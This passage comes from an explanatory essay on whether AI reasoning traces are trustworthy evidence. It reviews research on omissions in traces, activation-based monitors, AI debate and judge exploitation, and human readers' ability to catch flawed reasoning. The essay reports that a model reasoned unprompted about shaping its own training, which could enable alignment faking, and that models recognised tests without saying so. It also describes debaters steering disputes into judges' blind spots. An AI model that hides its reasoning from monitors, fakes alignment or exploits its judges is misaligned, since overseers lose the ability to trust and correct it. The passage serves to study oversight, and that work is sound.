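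As long as *m* is larger than *f*, an admission is the stronger evidence exactly when *f* is smaller than 1 − *m*, meaning that false admissions are rarer than omissions. Omissions are clearly common, and false admissions are probably rare where a sender gains nothing by making them, though this is harder to establish. To count false admissions, an experimenter would need to identify answers that a fact did *not* influence, and Bürger and colleagues explain that experiments like theirs generally can't do this.

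The rule can also fail. If 10% of honest traces seemed to contain an admission and only 5% of shortcuts went unmentioned, an admission would multiply the odds of a shortcut by 9.5, and a clean trace would divide them by 18. A careless reader could easily produce that 10% rate by counting every mention of a hint as an admission. When the hint in Young's data was someone's opinion, nearly all the traces mentioned it, but Sonnet classified only about half of those traces as treating it as a reason.

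Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, describes a recent case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). In transcripts from routine tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. It considered, for instance, that a bad action now might be reinforced in training and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman find this worrying because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals intact, and pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during earlier training.

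In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. The passages are strong evidence that the model can reason about its own training without being asked, because they are examples of it doing so. They are much weaker evidence that its goals are good, because a model with bad goals might write the same thing. In transcripts without such passages, the model may still have been considering its training.

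More text doesn't always settle such questions. OpenAI describes a model whose reasoning about tests became so elaborate that researchers had difficulty telling whether it thought it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

### Checking the trace against the model's internal activity

Newer models seem to need the written steps less. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into the trace. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak and colleagues had expected this. As models can do more in a single pass through their layers, fewer tasks require written steps, so a clean trace is evidence about fewer kinds of behaviour.

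Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, therefore wants monitors that examine a model's activations directly. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn them into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that loses too much information scores badly.

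Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, so anyone relying on the trace would have missed it. The researchers confirmed their case studies by other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. The second copy could in principle learn to use the words as a code, as the maze models did with their traces, which would mislead a person reading them.

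Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this type, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. As with admissions and clean traces, finding a problem with these tools seems to be stronger evidence than finding none. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, as optimistic that such work can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

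If the software company runs an open model, it could compare an agent's trace with its activations, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions for popular open models. If it rents a closed model, it has no access to the activations and often sees only a summary of the trace, so it would need another way to find out what the sender left out.

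## The view that reasoning becomes informative when an opponent can answer it

The company could give a third agent the same code and logs as the sender and reward it for showing that the diagnosis is wrong. That agent would have a reason to mention the two runs that failed with only one process running. On this view, the second agent should give weight to displayed reasoning only after a capable opponent has had a chance to challenge it.

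*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge names as the winner whichever said the most true and useful things. Neither has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. After training, a system can answer without holding a debate. The hope is that training will have favoured answers an opponent could not overturn.

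### Narrowing a dispute to a step the judge can check

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument and don't explore the others. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

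In a mathematical example, this shrinks a dispute to a single number. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

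| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | The half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The judge notes that 15 is 3 × 5 and rules against Alice. Four rounds were enough for 16 numbers, and 30 would be enough for a billion. The judge only has to add small counts and test one number. If Alice had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

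Disputes about software can narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI system defending a large code change and another reviewing it. The reviewer says a function returns a wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company runs a different version. A person can look up the version without understanding the code change.

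### What the theory assumes

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Let *r* be the chance that an opponent defeats a wrong answer and *w* the chance that it defeats a right one. If the claim holds, *r* is above 50% and *w* is below it. A receiver that accepts every answer that survives the debate then accepts a share 1 − *w* of right answers and 1 − *r* of wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for survival is (1 − *w*)/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 80% and *w* at 20%, surviving a debate multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4.

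Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much a limited judge could learn from perfect debaters. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, it can solve only problems whose answers it can compute. With one helper, it can also solve problems whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies them. For example, if the helper supplies the factors 89 and 97, the judge can multiply them to confirm that 8,633 is not prime. With two opponents playing optimally, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

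The theorem assumes that the judge is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, carries out every check correctly, and has no opinions of its own. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and worry about how well people would do as judges. A person may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite. They may also have to judge one inference from a proof thousands of pages long without knowing what its terms mean.

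The debaters also need to be well matched, since a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was wrong, which could take enormous work for a long range. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced this burden in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* with debates that an honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that takes exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, which gives up much of the benefit of narrowing the dispute.

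### Making the selections compete

The advocacy view's main point, that speakers choose what to show, also holds in debate. But an opponent gains by supplying what a speaker leaves out, so the receiver doesn't have to guess it.

Competition doesn't always reveal enough information, though. In the earlier example with ten signs, suppose the sender may show three favourable signs and the opponent three unfavourable ones. Both can do so 82% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and the receiver then learns nothing. In the other 18%, one side has fewer than three signs to show, which is very informative. If the opponent can't find three unfavourable signs, the odds in favour of the claim rise almost fourteenfold.

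Irving and colleagues suggest a better rule for evidence like this. One side summarises all the evidence, and the other may challenge any part of the summary. If the sender says that seven of the ten signs are favourable and the opponent can't find a false entry, the receiver can use all ten signs and multiply its odds by about 5. If the opponent objects, the receiver checks only the sign in dispute. Irving and colleagues note that this works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but that it's unclear whether it works in general.

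The opponent also needs access to the facts, and the judge needs some way to check any fact in dispute. As Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. If the logs of the 200 runs no longer exist, an opponent can say that the sender invented the 14 failures and the sender can deny it, but the second agent still can't tell which of them is right.

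A critic might still object that this trains AI systems to be convincing, and Irving and colleagues admit that it sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty instead. But trainers can't measure honesty directly, so two systems with a shared reward could agree on a lie. When the debaters compete, each has a reason to expose the other's lies.

### Flaws that neither side can find

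Bob may know that Alice's argument is wrong and still be unable to find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of those statements is false, but Bob can't tell which.

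If Bob guesses which range contains a factor, he will probably pick one that doesn't. Suppose only one of ten ranges contains a factor, and Alice divides each disputed range into ten again. After six rounds, Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the range with the factor every time. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

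In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward equal to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses that amount. They repeat this on the claim she picked until they reach one that the judge can decide. Alice also starts with a reward that depends on how probable Bob thinks her original answer is.

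With the large number, Bob can say that it almost certainly isn't prime, which makes Alice's starting reward tiny, and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so each is 90% likely to be empty. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something that isn't reflected in Bob's estimates.

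An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her smaller claims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about those claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If the probability that each smaller claim is wrong is at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρε*, where a low *ρ* means a stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 10. The honest side's guaranteed average reward is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the chain.

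A correct but delicate argument may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this errs on the side of safety, since the judge can't tell such an argument from an obfuscated one. Bob can still win on average against wrong answers, even if Alice's argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and save prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. In software, Bob might estimate where bugs are likely and ask for enough tests that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

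The guarantee covers rewards averaged over many questions, so it can help train honest systems but doesn't guarantee that the winner of any particular debate is right. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists who needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but it constructs him by a method that needs the right answers, which nobody could run in practice. Training would have to find him instead. The theory is also still being revised. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects it.

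### Judges whose mistakes a debater can predict

Suppose the judge in the prime example is wrong only about 15, which it thinks is prime. It classifies 94% of the 16 numbers correctly, but Alice can win every debate in which she claims seven primes by placing her miscount at 15. A judge's ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against a debater who knows its weaknesses.

*Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes letting Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions. Alice then wins only if her argument would survive that many mistakes, wherever they fall. In the example, Bob could overrule the judge on 15 and defeat the false count of seven. But if Alice honestly said that there are exactly six primes, he could overrule the judge on 13 and defeat her too. She would have to make a safer claim, for example that there are at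 least five.

The rule also requires specifying the full set of questions from which the small share is measured. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters steer nearly every dispute into that 1%. Irving acknowledges this. A commenter also objected that everything relevant to one hard question may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so Bob could overrule all of it. This objection seems serious whenever Bob can choose what to overrule after seeing the question.

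Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of judges *judge hacking*. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk. For example, three judges who all think 15 is prime are no better than one. But if one is wrong only about 15, another only about 9 and the third only about 1, the majority is right about every number.

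Real blind spots will overlap to some extent. If three judges each get about 10% of questions wrong, independently of one another, at least two of them will be wrong on about 2.8% of questions. That is far fewer than any one judge gets wrong, but a debater who can steer the dispute needs to find only one such question. Carro and colleagues note that Voudouris and his co-authors consider this worst case crucial.

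AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so a jury of them provides fewer independent votes than it has members. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between jurors' errors on LLMBar, a test for AI graders, in juries made up of Qwen3 models of one kind. By the standard formula for averaging correlated votes, five jurors with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when the jurors shared a prompt. A company that wants a diverse jury would have to measure whether its members make different mistakes.

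### Questioning a single model

Usually there is no opponent, and the receiver can only question the sender, which debate researchers call consultancy. The receiver then has more to do, because it must decide where to look. In the prime example, Bob led the judge to the false statement in four rounds. A judge who picked one of the 16 numbers at random would have had a 1 in 16 chance of finding it. With a billion numbers, Bob would need 30 rounds, and a random pick would almost certainly miss.

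Questioning can still work under certain conditions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts a method from computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The verifier can't see inside the model and doesn't need to know how it reached its answer. But the claim must stay the same throughout, and each check must have a known limit on its chance of passing a false claim, whatever the model outputs. The verifier must also decide in advance how much evidence is enough, and reject the claim if any check fails or time runs out. The model's answers to clarifying questions can help the verifier choose its next check, but they don't count as evidence.

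Some checks are much stronger than others. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements, but the schedule violates one. Checking one requirement at random has only a 5% chance of finding the violation. A claim about the product of two large matrices is easier to test, because Freivalds' check catches a wrong product at least half the time without repeating the multiplication. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent checks.

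More checks aren't always better, because a right answer can fail one if the model replies poorly or the person makes a mistake. Suppose a right answer has a 95% chance of passing each check and a wrong one at most 50%, allowing for human error. With five checks, the verifier accepts at least 77% of right answers and at most 3.1% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 25. With ten checks, the ratio is over 600, but the verifier may reject 40% of right answers. Zhang and colleagues treat these error rates as inputs that each application has to supply. Their simulations used a language model as the verifier, so they don't show how reliably people carry out such checks.

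In the payment case, the second agent would learn much more by running the test with the lock held until after the write than by asking the sender whether it is sure. If the lock isn't the cause and the fault still appears in 7% of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs in a row is only 0.93<sup>50</sup>, or 2.7%. But the 7% comes from the sender's count of 14 failures in 200 runs. If the true rate were 1%, a wrong diagnosis would pass the same test 61% of the time, so the second agent should first measure the failure rate for itself.

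## Do human readers judge answers better when they see the reasoning?

The engineer at the software company might also read the sender's page before the rewrite goes live. Researchers ran experiments on people in this position before language models wrote reasoning traces, and the early results weren't encouraging.

### Earlier experiments with explanations

By 2020, several studies had found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people it advised, so participants could improve just by agreeing with it more often. To rule this out, they chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and recruited 1,626 participants. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with the most influential words highlighted.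 Others answered questions from the American law school admission test and saw a short written argument for the AI's choice.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. For both beer reviews and law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's choice agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

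Explanations from a language model might help readers more than highlighted words, which aren't much of an argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 Americans answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta gave each participant four right answers and four wrong ones. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

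| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Most of the ratios are unusually low because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible. When participants saw no explanation or sources, their agreement was slight evidence that Theta was wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by about 5, which left the ratio just under 1.

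Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Without an explanation or sources, they wanted to ask one after 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%. This fits Nguyen's suggestion that a feeling of clarity can lead people to stop inquiring before they find the flaws.

### A direct test of reasoning traces

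In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a model wrote paragraph-long explanations of why a given answer was correct. Palod and colleagues compared explanations of this kind with reasoning traces. They wanted readers who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam.

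Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, an explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. In the table, *a*/*b* and *d′* measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones.

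| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | *a*/*b* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 0.54 |

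In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and did not raise their acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. The abstract calls both traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", but the figures for traces don't support this, and the description fits one-sided explanations only a little better. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no reasoning, which Palod and colleagues attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

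People who read the trace and people who read the two-sided text were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the abstract describes the two-sided text as the only condition that really improved this ability. In both groups, 60.4% of judgments were correct, and *d′* was almost the same. Readers of the trace accepted answers more readily, at 64.5%, compared with 57.3% for both readers of the two-sided text and people who saw the answer alone.

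Which text is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Assuming the rates are accurate, if half the answers are right, the two-sided text is better whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If 94% are right, it is better only when accepting a wrong answer does more than about 16 times as much harm.

The experiment is too small to settle this. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgments, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with these results. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for *a*/*b* would be about 0.9 to 1.4 for the answer alone, 1.1 to 1.7 for the trace, and 1.1 to 1.9 for the two-sided text. The trace's effect on right answers (15 points, give or take 13) is probably real. The two-sided text's effect on wrong answers (7 points, give or take 14) could easily be due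 to chance. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take more than 700 judgments of wrong answers in each group.

The true intervals must be wider still, because each person made eight judgments. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so half of all the judgments of wrong answers concern just two problems. If the trace for one of those two contained an obvious blunder, it would have a large effect on the result.

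### Who benefited from the reasoning

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. The next table shows the percentage of correct judgments in each case.

| The participant | Answer alone | Trace | Summary | Explanation for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
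| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did no better with reasoning than without it, and may have done worse. The first row probably rests on few judgments, though, since the researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. Those who didn't know the answer did worse than chance when they saw only the answer, and better when they saw any kind of reasoning. The one-sided explanation helped people who might have solved the problem more than people who couldn't, which would make sense if finding the flaws in a one-sided case takes some knowledge of the subject. But the summary shows the opposite pattern, so this difference may be noise.

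Participants also said the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces. We can use the percentages that Palod and colleagues report to calculate *a* and *b* separately for traces people found helpful and those they didn't. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 53% and 22%.

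So a trace that made sense to its reader was almost no guide to whether the answer was right, but readers' doubts about confusing traces were fairly well founded. People who found the two-sided text helpful accepted about 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. But participants gave these ratings after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had accepted its conclusion.

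### Arguments on both sides

Two-sided explanations resemble the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, except that neither side can answer the other. They can still help a reader, because a case for a false conclusion often has to include something false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, for example, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to argue that a true claim was false. The claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT counted proposals for future missions as visits. It also wrote that Neptune's 14 moons contradict the claim that it has more than 13, an error a reader can spot without knowing any astronomy.

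Arguments against an answer can also fail to identify any actual error. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, R1 had correctly evaluated an integral, and the arguments against its answer listed only mistakes that somebody might make, such as getting a sign wrong in the integration. An attentive reader could take the lack of a specific error as a sign that the answer was right, much as the second agent could if an opponent with full access found nothing specific to object to. But a model might produce the same generic list when asked for objections to a wrong answer, in which case the list wouldn't help the reader tell whether an answer is right.

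The earlier experiments with two-sided explanations found smaller benefits than Palod and colleagues did. Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false, with different kinds of help. Seeing ChatGPT's arguments on both sides made people less likely to accept its wrong verdicts than seeing only its verdict and explanation. But people who saw both sides judged the claims no more accurately than people who read only Wikipedia passages.

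Bansal and colleagues tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of just one, and found no significant difference in accuracy on any of the three tasks. They also tried showing the second explanation only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. One likely reason is that on the law test, someone who rejected the AI's choice still had to find the right answer among the other three.

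### Errors that readers miss

Palod and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, but not whether they noticed particular flaws in the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* tested this with 800 participants. Each saw one picture with a short text describing a social situation, a model's moral verdict on it, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers took reasoning with no known flaws and made versions that left out an important step, contradicted themselves, or invented details. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and how far they trusted the system.

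| Reasoning shown | Said it contained an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When asked whether there was an error, with no hint about where to look, people noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed about 60% of the omissions. So when a reader reports no error, that is weak evidence that nothing is missing. At these rates, it lowers the odds of a missing step by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2.7 for a contradiction. In the payment case, the engineer would probably notice two different failure counts on the page, but could easily miss that the sender had left out the two runs that count against its diagnosis.

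Omissions are also the most common flaw in practice. The researchers had GPT-5.2 check explanations from six models that handle images and text, and it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem too obvious to state. Participants may have excused some of the planted omissions for the same reason.

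Readers who missed the planted flaw averaged 4.08 on agreement and 3.12 on trust, close to the figures for reasoning with no planted flaw. Those who spotted it averaged 3.30 and 1.99. This doesn't establish that agreeing with a verdict makes people careless. People who disliked the verdict may have looked harder for errors, or people who found an error may have turned against the verdict, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

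The tone of the reasoning had a more clearly causal effect, because the researchers varied it at random. Participants reported an error in 50% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages appear to include reasoning with no planted flaw, so confident wording may partly have made people less willing to report any error, real or not. But the effect was strongest for omissions, which people already found hardest to notice.

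Kim and colleagues found that participants were less resistant to contradictions that occurred naturally. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the other explained wrong answers. This suggests that visible contradictions helped, but with only three such explanations, the particular questions may also account for some of the difference.

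### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

The engineer might know, for example, that a colleague changed the database settings last week, which the sender could not have found out. A good page of reasoning could lead the engineer to give that fact too little weight. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 people acting as hiring managers.

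Participants decided whether to hire a series of candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. For the first 20 candidates, they saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a personality rating. The formula that determined the right answers gave personality more weight than either of the other ratings. The AI never saw the personality rating, and the researchers told participants so. Each participant made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Some saw only a message that the AI was thinking, while others saw a brief or extensive version of its reasoning.

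| Reasoning shown | Final agreement with the AI, without the personality rating | Final agreement, with the rating | Gain in accuracy after the rating appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The reasoning gave participants no new facts, because they could already see the two ratings it discussed and it could not mention the third. Yet people who read it agreed with the AI about 4 points more often in the second half, when they had good reason to overrule it. Making them decide for themselves first didn't prevent this.

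Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people use their own knowledge less. People who read it do seem to have deferred more to the AI, but how much this hurt their accuracy is harder to judge. When participants and the AI had the same information, reading the reasoning made people slightly more accurate, because the AI was better than they were at using those two ratings. Their later gain was smaller partly because they started from a higher level, so it doesn't by itself mean that they finished lower. Everyone also went through the two halves in the same order and never learned which decisions were right. Someone who saw the AI misjudge several candidates because it lacked the personality rating might soon rely on it less.

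The length of the reasoning made almost no difference to how often people agreed with the AI. The extensive version followed three lines of thought to the recommendation, and the brief version followed only the first. People were right not to count the other two lines as extra support, since one model had written all three. It is unclear whether experts would behave the same way. A doctor may be more confident in her own knowledge of a patient, or may find the AI's medical language especially convincing.

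### Formats people like and formats that help

If readers miss flaws because traces are long and tangled, a better layout might help. Lim and colleagues tested six layouts on 50 people recruited in classes at the researchers' university. GPT-5 produced all the traces, and the researchers planted a single error in some of them. Participants had to find the error or report that there wasn't one.

| Format | Located the planted error | Reported an error in correct reasoning | Chose it as overall favourite |
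|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence of steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| List of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |
| One chain chosen by majority vote among several | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |

The plain sequence did best on both measures, and participants rated it the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most. But when Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, participants favored the list of subproblems, the format in which people most often saw errors that weren't there.

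Each participant saw each format only once in this part of the study, so every percentage comes from a few dozen judgments at most. The gap in false reports between the plain sequence and the plan may be a difference of about three people. The gap in locating errors is much larger and probably more reliable. The planted errors may also have been easier to see in some formats than in others, regardless of how participants read them.

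*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format designed for checking. It breaks the reasoning into steps that a reader can verify one at a time. Each step comes with its goal and assumptions, and a click highlights the earlier steps that step depends on. Eighty people judged four answers to arithmetic word problems, two right and two wrong, shown either in this format or as an ordinary trace.

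People who used the new format found it more useful and easier to use. They judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw the ordinary trace, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of the 37 people who used the new format recognised at least one wrong answer as wrong, compared with 24 of the 43 who saw the ordinary trace. Schröppel suggests that length may be the reason, because steps that each make sense alone have to repeat their context, which made the text about three times as long. That seems plausible, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to make reasoning easier to check by spelling everything out.

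*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that divides a reasoning trace into phases and summarizes each one, with the original text a click away. In a test with 18 people, the tool helped them understand the model's approach with less effort than reading the raw text. It might not help them spot wrong answers, though, since participants in the other two studies often overestimated how well they could judge reasoning.

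### Something to check the reasoning against

Reasoning seems to help people most when they can check it against something outside the text. A plain layout and a case against the answer may also help, but there is less evidence for either.

The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were an exception to the general pattern. Explaining the AI's choice made people about 5% more accurate on the reviews it got wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so participants could probably tell that the AI was wrong. They also reported ignoring its help more often than people on the other tasks did.

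In Si and colleagues' study, some participants judged claims after reading Wikipedia passages, and others after reading ChatGPT's explanations. The passage readers never saw ChatGPT's verdicts, but they reached the same verdict on 79% of the claims it had judged correctly and 46% of those it had misjudged, a ratio of 1.7. The explanation readers agreed with ChatGPT on 87% and 65%, a ratio of 1.3. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations) because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If it had been right about half of them, the same rates would have given about 67% and 61%.

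These ratios are rough because each group had only 16 people. People also took longer with the passages, spending about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute with the explanations.

People don't always check answers, even when they can. Schröppel's participants needed only school arithmetic to verify every step and could earn a bonus for doing well, but they still misjudged about a third of the answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened any of the sources. When people did open one, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they left the available sources closed, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, so their agreement was no guide to whether Theta was right. Some of this difference may be because careful people were more likely to open sources. The links were also real and mostly accurate,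 which isn't always true of links from a language model.

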